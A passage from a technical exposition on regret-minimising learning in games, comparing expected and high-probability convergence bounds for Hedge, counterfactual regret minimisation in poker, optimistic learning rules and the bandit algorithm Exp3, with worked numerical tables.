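In the expected bound, the surprises average to zero and only the Hedge term remains, so the distribution of play averaged over runs is an ε-CCE after T = ln m / (2ε²) rounds. The high-probability guarantee needs (1 + √(ln(n/δ) / ln m))² times as many rounds, a factor that does not depend on ε.

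For two players and a gap of ε = 0.05, the formulas give these numbers of rounds:

| Actions per player | Expected bound | High probability, δ = 0.05 | High probability, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 139 | 1,516 | 2,577 |
| 10 | 461 | 2,364 | 3,654 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 6,356 | 8,382 |

At δ = 0.05, the high-probability guarantee takes 10.9 times as many rounds as the expected one with two actions, 5.1 times as many with ten, and 2.3 times as many with a million. The ratio falls because learning takes longer with more actions, while the random variation from the player's own draws stays the same size.

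Adding players requires few extra rounds, because n enters only through ln(n/δ). A hundred players at δ = 0.05 need the same 3,654 rounds as two players at δ = 0.001. Reducing the gap has a much larger effect, and at ε = 0.01 every number in the table is 25 times as large.

Solving the same formula for δ gives a bound on the failure probability after any number of rounds. With two players, ten actions and ε = 0.05, this bound is above 1 until about round 1,104, so before then it guarantees nothing about the run in progress. The expected bound already guarantees from round 461 that the distribution of play averaged over runs is an ε-CCE. After round 1,104 the bound on the failure probability falls quickly, reaching about 1 in 90,000 at round 5,000.

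These figures assume the players tune Hedge's learning rate to the horizon. With Chernov's decreasing learning rate, the Hedge term is √2 times as large. The expected bound then requires 921 rounds and the high-probability bound at δ = 0.05 requires 3,307, so the ratio falls to 3.6.

These numbers compare guarantees, not observed times. Hedge's bound covers the worst possible sequence of payoffs, so players in an actual game may come within 0.05 of equilibrium long before round 461. The ratio of 5.1 also doesn't mean that an actual run takes five times as long to settle as the average over runs, because drawn actions may fluctuate less than the allowance for luck permits.

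### When players see exact expected payoffs

Exact feedback gives players the average payoffs ūₜ(a). The high-probability bound on realised regret is worse with exact feedback than with payoffs against drawn actions, even though exact feedback seems like better information.

Hedge now limits mixed-strategy regret. To get from there to realised regret, fix an action a. The payoff difference uₜ(a) − uₜ(Aₜ) has average ūₜ(a) − pₜ·ūₜ given the past, so the deviations from that average are again martingale differences. Two things have changed:

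- The payoff difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2, and this doubles the allowance for luck.
- The bound has to hold for all m fixed actions at once, because the best one in hindsight depends on what the others drew. Each action gets a failure probability of δ/m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, realised regret is then at most √(T ln m / 2) + √(2T ln(m/δ)). The √(T log(m/δ)) term in *No Coin Left Behind* has the same form. For n players the horizon becomes

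T = (√(ln m) + 2√(ln(mn/δ)))² / (2ε²),

which is about 8,225 rounds at δ = 0.05 and 12,204 at δ = 0.001 for two players with ten actions and ε = 0.05.

The extra rounds are needed because a player who learns from exact probabilities never reacts to the actions actually drawn, yet realised regret compares it with the best reply to those actions. If player 2 happens to draw heads more often than its probabilities suggest, a player 1 who learns from drawn actions shifts towards heads and recovers some of the loss. The bound for drawn actions needs no union bound over fixed actions because Hedge's regret guarantee already covers all of them.

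### What weaker inequalities cost

Simpler tools than the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can also turn an expected regret guarantee into a high-probability one, but they need far more rounds when the failure probability is small.

**Chebyshev's inequality** uses the variance. Each surprise has variance at most 1/4, because it lies in an interval of length 1. Martingale differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is at most T/4, and the chance that the sum reaches x is at most T/(4x²). Setting this to δ/n gives an allowance of ½√(nT/δ) and a horizon of

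T = (√(ln m / 2) + ½√(n/δ))² / ε².

**Markov's inequality** uses only the mean. Because realised regret can be negative, the inequality has to apply to its positive part. The sum of surprises averages zero, so its positive part averages half its absolute value, which is at most half of √T/2. The positive part of regret therefore averages at most √T(√(ln m / 2) + 1/4). Markov's inequality then gives

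T = ( n(√(ln m / 2) + 1/4) / (δε) )².

For two players, ten actions and ε = 0.05, the horizons are as follows:

| Inequality | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | Growth of T as δ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | 2,364 | 3,654 | ln(1/δ) |
| Chebyshev | 7,175 | 219,655 | 1/δ |
| Markov | 1.1 million | 2.8 billion | 1/δ² |

At δ = 0.05, a proof using Chebyshev's inequality needs three times as many rounds as one using Azuma–Hoeffding, which may be tolerable. At δ = 0.001, it needs 60 times as many. The players and their rule are the same in every row, and only the proof differs. A theorem can therefore require a long horizon because of how it was proved, as happened with a well-known method for solving poker.

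### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In poker, a player makes several decisions in one hand without knowing the opponent's cards. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, in which each branch is a move by a player or by chance, such as the deal of a card. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart. For example, one information set may contain every situation in which the player holds a queen and the opponent has just bet, whatever card the opponent holds.

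One could treat each complete plan for the whole game as a single action and run Hedge on the plans, but the number of plans is far too large. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate regret matcher at every information set instead. Each of its iterations plays the part of a round:

1. The program works through the tree and computes the *counterfactual value* of every action at every information set. This is the payoff that follows the action, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would let play reach that point if the player were trying to get there.
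2. At each information set it adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and regret matching turns these totals into the strategy for the next iteration.

A player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at their information sets, so keeping each of those small keeps the player's overall regret small. If both players do this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

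The regret here is mixed-strategy regret, because the program works with probabilities instead of playing hands. Plain CFR is deterministic, but it goes through the whole tree in every iteration. Monte Carlo CFR visits a random part of the tree and scales the payoffs so that the estimated regrets are correct on average. Its strategies depend on the sample, so two runs of the program give different answers.

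*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) described a family of such methods, including two new ones. In *external sampling*, the program tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating, but samples a single action wherever chance or the opponent moves. In *outcome sampling*, it samples one complete play of the game and updates only the information sets along it.

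They timed the methods on four games with between 22 and 98 million positions:

| Game | One iteration of plain CFR | One iteration of external sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Card Poker, 500 cards | 28 s | 99 µs | 280,000 |
| Princess and Monster (pursuit on a grid) | 120 s | 28 ms | 4,300 |
| Goofspiel (bidding with cards) | 110 s | 150 ms | 730 |
| Latent Tic-Tac-Toe (delayed disclosure of moves) | 38 s | 70 ms | 540 |

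Sampling saves time as long as it does not increase the number of iterations by more than the ratio in the last column.

### From 1/δ to ln(1/δ)

For plain CFR, Lanctot and colleagues prove that a player's regret per iteration is at most ΔM√A/√T. Here Δ is the range of the payoffs, A is the largest number of actions at any information set, and M measures the size of the game for that player. For external sampling they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

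(1 + √2/√δ) · ΔM√A/√T.

They say this requires only a constant factor more iterations, with the constant depending on the desired confidence. The factor is (1 + √(2/δ))², which is 54 at δ = 0.05 and 2,090 at δ = 0.001. At δ = 0.001 it exceeds the per-iteration speedup from sampling in Goofspiel and Latent Tic-Tac-Toe, so the theorem does not guarantee that sampling is faster than plain CFR on those two games.

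In the Goofspiel experiments, however, both sampling methods needed only a few million visits to positions in the tree to bring the exploitability gap below 0.5, while plain CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling also did much better than plain CFR in the other games, except Latent Tic-Tac-Toe.

The dependence on 1/δ comes from the proof. A lemma in the technical-report version of *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* applies Markov's inequality to the square of a random quantity, as the proof of Chebyshev's inequality does.

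Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced that step with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. They run a deterministic learning rule on estimated payoffs that are correct on average given the past. For any comparison strategy fixed in advance, each round's true regret minus its estimated regret is then a martingale difference. In external sampling, the true regret over T iterations exceeds the estimated regret by at most 2Δ√(2T ln(1/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This excess grows with √(ln(1/δ)) instead of √(1/δ), which they call an exponential improvement.

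Farina and colleagues carry the bound over to the exploitability gap directly, but this step needs more care because the gap compares each player with the strategy that turned out best, which depends on the samples. The bound therefore has to hold for all comparison strategies at once, as with exact feedback in a simple game. One of the N complete plans is always a best comparison strategy, so a union bound over these plans is enough and changes ln(1/δ) to ln(N/δ).

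In One-Card Poker, player 1 has three plans for each card (bet, pass and then fold, or pass and then call), which makes N = 3⁵⁰⁰ and ln N about 549. The number of iterations that each bound requires for player 1, as a multiple of what plain CFR's bound requires, is:

| Bound for external sampling | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues | 54 | 2,090 |
| Farina and colleagues, for one comparison strategy | 1.16 | 1.25 |
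| The same with a union over all plans | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The repair weakens the bound somewhat, but the main result of Farina and colleagues still holds. The failure probability δ now has little effect, because ln(1/δ) is at most 7 here, while ln N is 549. In Goofspiel, where M is about 90,000, the same calculation gives less than 7 per cent more iterations than plain CFR. With the repair, the guarantee for external sampling agrees with its measured speed.

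Outcome sampling is harder to control. To keep the estimate correct on average, the program has to divide the payoff by the probability of the action it sampled, so rarely sampled actions produce very large estimates. Lanctot and colleagues found that choosing a uniformly random action 60 per cent of the time worked well. With two actions per decision, each then has a probability of at least 0.3, but the combined probability of ten of the player's own decisions in a row can be as low as 0.3¹⁰, which gives the payoff a weight of about 170,000. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) points out that this weight grows exponentially with depth.

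Farina and colleagues reduce the problem with a *balanced* sampling strategy, which gives every sequence of the player's own actions a probability of at least one over the number of such sequences. The allowance for luck then grows in proportion to that number instead of exponentially with depth. A player has 6,007 sequences in the larger version of Leduc poker they test, so the bound is still far weaker than for external sampling.

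Another version of the bound uses the variance of the martingale differences instead of their range. The allowance for luck then grows only like ln ln T if the estimates vary little, but still like √T, with slightly worse logarithmic factors, if they vary a lot. Lower-variance estimates can therefore improve the guarantee as well as the practical speed.

### Later work on sampled regret

The 2009 bound remained in use after 2020. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) quote it, with its factor of 1 + √2/√δ, for their own method in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which replaces the tables of regrets with neural networks, also quotes it. Other papers adopted the newer framework of stochastic regret minimisation. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses this framework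 and its high-probability bound in a method that starts from a small part of the game and adds strategies as it goes.

Li and colleagues changed how the program deals the cards. Ordinary sampling draws each card independently, so some cards come up too often by chance. Their sampler gives each chance node in the tree its own evenly spread sequence with a random starting point, and continues that sequence whenever the program returns to the node. After N visits, each card's frequency differs from its probability by order (ln N)/N, compared with about 1/√N for independent draws.

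In 200 paired runs per game, the final exploitability fell by 28 per cent in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and by 25 per cent in the slightly larger Leduc poker. It did not change detectably in the dice game Liar's Dice or in four endgames from Libratus, the program that beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. In the endgames, a run returned to a typical chance node only 3 to 10 times in 1,000 iterations, compared with 678 times in Kuhn poker, so an evenly spread sequence could do little to help.

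The sampler that works better in practice has weaker theoretical guarantees. Each card drawn at a node depends on earlier ones, so the error of an estimate need not average zero given the past, and the martingale argument fails. Li and colleagues prove their convergence bound for a variant that restarts every sequence at random before each pass through the tree, but they also show that this variant samples exactly as independent draws do, so it has no advantage over them. The logarithmic bound of Farina and colleagues also holds for this variant, because that bound depends only on how the program samples in each pass. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a similar variant that restarts once per iteration was no better than ordinary sampling. It is still unknown whether the version that helps in practice always converges.

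Other recent work does not assume that a program can look at the whole game. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses outcome sampling to train neural networks on complete plays, without a perfect simulator of the game. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) gives a method for games that need not be zero-sum. The method learns from observed plays and needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, the same dependence on ε as Hedge in a simple game. A known lower bound shows that no method can improve on that order. Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, obtain near-optimal high-probability bounds for such games even when a player learns only its own payoff and its opponents react to its play.

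## Fast convergence of strategies, slow convergence of play

Hedge's horizons grow like 1/ε² because its regret bound grows like √T. That bound holds for every sequence of payoffs, but when all players learn gradually, their payoffs also change gradually. *Optimistic* learning rules exploit this by predicting that the next payoff vector will resemble the last one. When all players use such a rule, each player's mixed-strategy regret grows far more slowly than √T, and under the newest rules it never exceeds a constant. The realised regret of the actions they draw can still grow like √T.

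### Counting the last payoff vector twice

Optimistic Hedge gives action a the following weight for round t + 1:

exp( η [ū₁(a) + … + ūₜ(a) + ūₜ(a)] ).

Optimistic Hedge counts ūₜ(a) twice, using the second copy as a prediction of action a's payoff in the next round. If heads has had a payoff of 0.6 and tails 0.4 in each of five rounds, Hedge compares totals of 3 and 2, while Optimistic Hedge compares 3.6 and 2.4.

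For learning rates up to 1/8, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, give this bound, which they take from Daskalakis and colleagues:

mixed-strategy regret ≤ (ln m)/η + (2η/3) Σₜ Vₜ(ūₜ − ūₜ₋₁) − (η/3) Σₜ Vₜ(ūₜ₋₁).

Here Vₜ is the variance across actions when the player draws from pₜ, and ū₀ is zero. The added sum measures how wrong the guesses were, and the subtracted sum measures how much the payoffs differed between actions. Hedge's bound has ηT/8 in place of both sums, so η has to be of order 1/√T. When the guesses are good, η can be much larger, which makes (ln m)/η much smaller.

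In a game the guesses are good because a player's expected payoffs change only when the opponents' mixed strategies change, and these strategies change by order η per round. Each squared error is then of order η², so the errors add at most order η³T to the bound. Balancing this against the bound's 1/η term gives a learning rate of order T^(−1/4) and regret of order T^(1/4). Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire proved this rate in 2015.

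The argument needs exact feedback (payoffs against the opponents' probabilities), as do all the fast rates below. If players of matching pennies saw payoffs against drawn actions instead, the payoff of heads would jump between 0 and 1 however slowly the strategies moved, and the last payoff would predict the next one poorly. In a simulation in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), drawn actions moved two players of matching pennies from the equilibrium of even probabilities to nearly pure strategies within 3,000 rounds. The players updated their weights after each draw with a fixed learning rate of 0.1.

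### From T^(1/4) to a constant

Plain Hedge cannot match these rates even with exact feedback. Daskalakis and colleagues point to a result of Chen and Peng that Hedge's regret is at least of order √T in some games with two players and two actions each. The bounds for optimistic rules, up to constant factors, have improved as follows:

| Date | Rule | Bound on each player's mixed-strategy regret |
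|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic Hedge and related rules | √n log m · T^(1/4) |
| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players only | (log m)^(5/6) · T^(1/6) |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | n log m log⁴T |
| 2022 | LRL-OFTRL | nm log T |
| 2025 | Cautious Optimism | n log²m log T |
| August 2026 | ECHO-OFTRL | n²¹ log⁴m |
| September 2026 | HOOD | n³ log²m |
| September 2026 | Optimistic Hedge | √n log m log T |
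| September 2026 | MORM | √n log m |
| November 2026 | Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge | √n log m |

The 2021 regret bound of Daskalakis and colleagues was the first for general games that grew more slowly than any power of T. Payoffs that stay small can change a lot from round to round only if they oscillate quickly. To rule out such oscillations, they took the differences between successive payoffs, then the differences between those differences, and so on up to about log T times, and showed that these shrink rapidly when all players use Optimistic Hedge with a small learning rate. Their proof needed a learning rate of order 1/(n log⁴T). *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* sharpened the estimates to allow a rate of order 1/(√n log T), which reduced the regret bound's dependence on T from log⁴T to log T.

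Removing T altogether from the bound on each player's regret required a way to handle negative regret. The 2015 analysis already bounded the sum of all players' regrets by a constant, but one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret in that sum, as in Example B. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) lowers a player's learning rate when its regret becomes very negative. That player is beating every fixed action by a wide margin, so it can safely learn more slowly, and the others then face steadier payoffs.

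Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, obtained the first constant bound for every player in every finite game. Their rule, ECHO-OFTRL, works with the positive part of regret, so that nothing can cancel, and predicts the next payoffs from a cascade of moving averages instead of from the last round alone. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, found a closely related rule independently. Their proof traces each prediction error back to its causes:

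1. A player's payoffs change because some opponent's strategy changed.
2. That opponent's strategy changed because its own payoffs had changed, which leads back to a further player.
3. If a player turns up twice in this chain, terms already in the regret bound control the error. The chain can therefore continue only by reaching a new player, and it ends when no new players are left.

The prediction therefore has to use n + 1 past rounds, and the bounds grow quickly with n. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, went back to using only the last round. Their rule, MORM, is a form of regret matching in which the last round's payoffs multiply the weight of each action instead of adding to its record.

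### What a third player does to Optimistic Hedge

*A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that in every finite game, plain Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate also has a regret bound that does not depend on T. The proof gives no value for the bound. Dagan and colleagues then showed that it depends heavily on the number of players. With two players and a learning rate of order 1/m, regret is at most a constant multiple of m log m. With three or more players, for any small fixed learning rate the players share, there are games in which some player's regret reaches 2^(cnm), where c is a positive constant.

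With two players, each one's payoffs change only when the other changes strategy, which limits the errors. A third player can be affected by the other two as they cycle without affecting them. If its payoffs oscillate by ω radians per round, the growth of its regret is proportional to ½ − cos ω. Oscillations with a period longer than six rounds therefore lower its regret, because the last payoff predicts the next one well, and faster oscillations raise it. In the games that Dagan and colleagues construct, the third player faces a cycle of four rounds. A small learning rate produces only slow oscillations, so the construction chains together blocks of eight actions, each oscillating twice as fast as the one before. Slower learning requires more blocks and so more actions, which is the source of the exponential.

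This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which uses a learning rate chosen for a particular T. The problem appears when players keep the rate fixed for long enough.

Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid the exponential by letting each player lower its own learning rate when a smoothed version of its regret is large, whether positive or negative. A variant that uses ordinary regret instead can have regret proportional to T. In their simulations, regret under a fixed rate levelled off at values that grew exponentially with the numbers of players and actions, while regret under the adaptive rate stayed much lower.

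### Large constants

A regret bound that stops growing with T helps only once T is large compared with the constant. For two players with ten actions each, the published bounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 for the averaged product distribution after the following numbers of rounds. The HOOD figure is half of Abbadi and colleagues' bound because payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, while their bound allows payoffs between −1 and 1.

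| Rule | Bound on regret | Rounds for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | √(T ln m / 2) | 461 |
| MORM, Soleymani and Piliouras | 96√n (2 + ln m) = 584 | 11,700 |
| Adaptive Optimistic Hedge, Ha and Luo | 5120√n ln m = 16,700 | 333,000 |
| HOOD, Abbadi and colleagues | 18,500 | 371,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge with a rate tuned to T, Dagan and colleagues | about 8704√n ln m ln T | 9.1 million |
| ECHO-OFTRL, Liu and colleagues | 2¹¹² n²¹ (1 + ln(m + 1))⁴ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

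Even without the factor 2¹¹², a bound of n²¹ ln⁴m would take about a billion rounds. Liu and colleagues say they did not try to optimise either exponent. Their contribution was to show that a constant bound is possible. Soleymani and colleagues point out that the 2021 bound also has very large hidden constants, and that its proof works only for long horizons.

MORM's guarantee becomes better than Hedge's after about 296,000 rounds, when both guarantee a gap of 0.002. Even before then, an optimistic rule may do better than plain Hedge in an actual game.

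### Two players who are at equilibrium from the start

The fast bounds all apply to the players' probabilities, not to the actions they draw. In matching pennies, if both players start with even probabilities and use Optimistic Hedge with exact feedback, their two actions always have equal expected payoffs. The probabilities therefore never change, and each player tosses a fair coin in every round. As in the earlier example of six tosses, mixed-strategy regret is 0, and the averaged product distribution is the Nash equilibrium from round 1.

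Let N be the number of heads player 2 shows in T rounds. Player 1's best fixed action in hindsight earns the larger of N and T − N, which equals T/2 + |N − T/2|. Player 1 earns T/2 on average, so its expected realised regret is the expected value of |N − T/2|.

For even T, write T = 2k. The chance of j heads is C(2k, j)/2²ᵏ, where C(2k, j) is the number of ways to choose j rounds out of 2k. Heads and tails are symmetric, so the average is twice the sum of (j − k) C(2k, j)/2²ᵏ over j > k. Each term satisfies

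(j − k) C(2k, j) = k [ C(2k − 1, j − 1) − C(2k − 1, j) ],

so almost everything in the sum cancels and leaves k C(2k − 1, k), which is half of k C(2k, k). The result is

expected realised regret = (T/2) · C(T, T/2) / 2ᵀ ≈ √(T/2π) ≈ 0.4√T,

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials.

| Rounds | Mixed-strategy regret | Expected realised regret | √(T/2π) | Expected realised regret per round |
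|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 39.89 | 39.89 | 0.004 |

Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, every action earns player 1 an average of 1/2, so every learning rule has the same expected realised regret of about 0.4√T. Hedge's bound for two actions is 0.59√T, so no rule could improve on that guarantee by more than about a third.

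Realised regret varies a good deal around this average from run to run. Player 1's realised regret is the larger of its regret for not always showing heads and its regret for not always showing tails. Each round, one of these goes up or down by 1 and the other does not change. Over a long run, they therefore behave like independent normal variables with standard deviation √(T/2), so the chance that realised regret is at most x√(T/2) is Φ(x)², where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most x. After 10,000 rounds, realised regret is negative in 25% of runs and above 138 in 5%.

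By the same calculation, the empirical distribution of play needs about 1,000 rounds to have a gap of at most 0.05 in 95 per cent of runs, even though the strategies were perfect throughout. The high-probability guarantee for Hedge with two actions requires 1,516 rounds. Most of those are needed because play is sampled, so a better proof could not remove them.

### Faster learning does not shorten the wait for play

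Adding the allowance for luck under exact feedback to MORM's constant of 584 gives a guarantee for the drawn actions. With two players, ten actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this guarantee takes about 21,900 rounds, compared with 8,225 for Hedge with exact feedback and 2,364 for Hedge when it learns from the drawn actions. As ε shrinks, the constant becomes unimportant but the allowance for luck does not, so MORM's requirement approaches 12/ε², about twice the 5.9/ε² that Hedge needs when it learns from the drawn actions.

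Fast rates are much more useful for computing an equilibrium than for describing what players did. A program that computes an equilibrium works with probabilities and can output the averaged product distribution without sampling any actions.

The √T lower bound also requires that the players keep mixing. If a game has a pure equilibrium and the players settle on it, they soon draw the same actions every round, so chance has little effect on their regret. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* proves logarithmic regret when the Nash equilibrium is unique and pure and both players use the paper's algorithm.

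### Measuring a player against the value of the game

In matching pennies, the 0.4√T comes entirely from the benchmark, which picks the side that happened to do better. In a two-player zero-sum game a player can use a benchmark that does not depend on the draws:

- *Nash regret* is T times the value of the game, minus the player's expected total payoff.
- *Pure-strategy maximin regret* replaces the value with the most that a player can guarantee by always taking one fixed action. In matching pennies this is 0, because an opponent can beat any fixed action, while the value is 1/2.

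Pure-strategy maximin regret is never larger than Nash regret, which is never larger than pseudo-regret. The first two are easier benchmarks and allow much smaller bounds under bandit feedback, even against an opponent who reacts to the learner's play and need not follow any particular learning rule.

*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) bounds Nash regret by C log²(eT) for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions, where C depends on the game. The player does not know the payoffs at the start, and after each round it sees its own noisy payoff and the opponent's action. Estimating the payoffs and playing the equilibrium of the estimated game can lead to regret of order √T, because the player repeats the same estimation error every round. Zhang's algorithm stays near an estimated equilibrium but shifts its probabilities in response to the opponent's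 actions. An opponent who keeps exploiting an error has to play in a lopsided way, and the shifts then give the player payoffs above the game's value, which offset the loss from the error. If the player does not see the opponent's actions, Nash regret is at least of order √T even in some small family of games with two actions per player.

In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) bound the pure-strategy maximin regret of a player who cannot see the opponent's actions. The player uses Tsallis-INF, a bandit rule that estimates the missing payoffs from the ones it observes. If the game has a strict pure equilibrium, where either player would do worse by deviating alone, the regret is at most of order log T. If the game has no pure equilibrium, the regret stays below a constant.

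With payoffs between −1 and 1, pseudo-regret is at most 8√(mT) + 2. When there is no pure equilibrium, the value exceeds the pure-strategy benchmark by some Δ > 0 in every round, so pure-strategy maximin regret is at most 8√(mT) + 2 − ΔT. Because ΔT eventually outgrows 8√(mT), this bound never exceeds the constant 16m/Δ + 2. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, where m = 2 and Δ = 1, the constant is 34, and the bound is negative after about 132 rounds.

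Neither benchmark is very informative about equilibrium. Against an opponent who always shows heads, a player who tosses fair coins has a Nash regret of 0 but would have earned T/2 more by always showing heads.

Zhang and Ito and colleagues all state their bounds in expectation, so the bounds only loosely limit the payoff in a single run. With payoffs of 0 and 1, a player who tosses fair coins in matching pennies has a Nash regret of exactly 0 and an expected total of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The standard deviation of that total is 50, and in one run out of twenty the player earns less than about 4,918. The bounds also allow large losses in rare runs, because they limit only the average shortfall. At 10,000 rounds, log²(eT) is 104, so if C were 1, Zhang's bound would permit a rule that earns 5,000 in 98 per cent of runs and nothing in the other 2 per cent, an average shortfall of 100.

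## How small expected regret can hide large regret in some runs

Exp3, the standard rule for bandit feedback, has expected regret that grows only like √T against any sequence of payoffs fixed in advance. On some of those sequences, however, its regret is at least T/4 with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This happens because of how a bandit player estimates the payoffs it did not see.

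### Exp3 and importance weighting

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced Exp3 in 1995. The name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", and the rule is Hedge with estimates in place of the missing payoffs. It is easier to state with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the payoff. Let ℓₜ(a) be the loss of action a in round t, and let L̂(a) be the action's estimated total loss, which starts at zero. A round goes like this:

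1. The player draws an action, taking action a with a probability pₜ(a) proportional to exp(−η L̂(a)).
2. It observes the loss of the action it drew.
3. It divides this loss by the probability it had given that action and adds the result to the action's estimated total. The other estimated totals stay the same.

The division in step 3 is called *importance weighting*. In round 5 of the six-round run of matching pennies, player 1 showed heads with probability 4/5 and lost. A bandit player would estimate a loss of 1/(4/5) = 1.25 for heads and 0 for tails. If it had shown tails, it would have won, and both estimates would have been 0. The estimate for heads therefore averages 4/5 × 1.25 = 1, the true loss. The average equals the true loss for any probability p > 0, because an estimate that equals ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise averages ℓ.

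The variance of the estimate is ℓ²(1 − p)/p. For a loss of 1, the variance is 1 when p is 1/2, 99 when p is 1/100, and 9,999 when p is 1/10,000. The player rarely takes an action whose probability is 1/10,000, but when it does, it estimates a loss of 1 as 10,000.

The proof of Exp3's bound follows the sum of the weights, as Hedge's does. In every run, and for every action a,

(player's total loss) − L̂(a) ≤ (ln m)/η + (η/2) Σ_b L̂(b),

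where the estimated totals are those at the end of the run. If L(a) is the true total loss of action a, adding L̂(a) − L(a) to both sides gives

(player's total loss) − L(a) ≤ (ln m)/η + (η/2) Σ_b L̂(b) + [ L̂(a) − L(a) ].

On average over runs, the bracket is zero and each L̂(b) is at most T. The pseudo-regret is therefore at most (ln m)/η + ηmT/2, which equals √(2Tm ln m) when the learning rate is η = √(2 ln m / (mT)). Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) prove the bound in this form in *The Exp3 Algorithm*, a chapter of their textbook *Bandit Algorithms*.

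Exp3's bound is 2√m times Hedge's. Seldin attributes the factor √m to seeing one payoff instead of all of them. For two players with ten actions each, Exp3 guarantees that the run-averaged distribution has a gap of at most 0.05 after about 18,400 rounds, compared with 461 for Hedge with full information. According to Farina's lecture notes, *Learning in games* (2024), no bandit rule can improve on the order √(mT). A rule based on the *Tsallis entropy* has pseudo-regret of at most that order.

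The difference L̂(a) − L(a) can be large in a single run. The estimation errors have mean zero given the past, so they are martingale differences, like the surprises in Hedge's regret. But the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires a fixed bound on their size, and an error can be as large as 1/p.

### One unlucky draw

Suppose a player uses Exp3 for 10,000 rounds with two actions that have the following losses per round:

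| | Rounds 1 to 5,000 | Rounds 5,001 to 10,000 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 5,000 |

Action 1 is better overall but looks worse for the first half. The learning rate is 0.0083, and the bound on expected regret is 166.

By round 4,000, action 1 has a true total loss of 1,200. Suppose its estimated total is 1,106 and action 2's is still 0. Exp3 then takes action 1 with probability 1/10,000 in each round, so the player has a 9.5 per cent chance of drawing it at least once in the 1,000 rounds left in the first half. If that happens, Exp3 divides the loss of 0.3 by 1/10,000 to get 3,000, and the estimated total jumps to 4,106.

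In the second half, action 2 loses every round, and its estimated total rises by about 1 per round. The player goes on taking action 2 until the two estimated totals are about level:

| | No further draw of action 1 (90.5%) | One further draw (9.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Player's loss in the first half | about 85 | about 85 |
| Player's loss in the second half | about 1,106 | about 4,106 |
| Player's total loss | about 1,190 | about 4,190 |
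| Total loss of action 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Realised regret | about −310 | about 2,690 |

The average over the two outcomes is about −25, but the standard deviation is 880. If a player in a game had the unlucky run, the empirical distribution of play would have a gap of at least 0.27, even though the bound on expected regret is only 0.017 per round.

The player's loss in the second half is close to the estimated total loss of action 1, and this estimate is correct on average. In most runs the estimate is too low, so the player returns to action 1 early and ends with negative regret. This offsets the large regret in the few runs where the estimate is far too high.

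### Regret of T/4 at every horizon

Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that this instability persists in longer runs. For Exp3 with any reasonable learning rate and any large enough T, there is a two-action loss sequence on which realised regret is at least T/4 with probability greater than 1/131. They also simulated 10,000 rounds, with 500 runs for each of several values of the first-half loss between 0.28 and 0.30. The distribution of regret was so lopsided that its median equalled its upper quartile.

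*On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Pogodin and Lattimore, 2019) extends the result to a class of rules that choose the probabilities minimising the expected estimated loss plus a penalty for uneven probabilities. Exp3 uses an entropy penalty, and the Tsallis rule uses −2Σ√p. The theorem requires that when an action's estimated total loss exceeds the other's by a fixed fraction of T, its probability is at most of order 1/T. Then, for every large enough T, some loss sequence gives regret of at least T/4 with probability at least c, where c > 0 depends on the rule but not on T.

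Their loss sequence has the same form as the example, with a loss of α per round for action 1 in the first half. The proof goes as follows:

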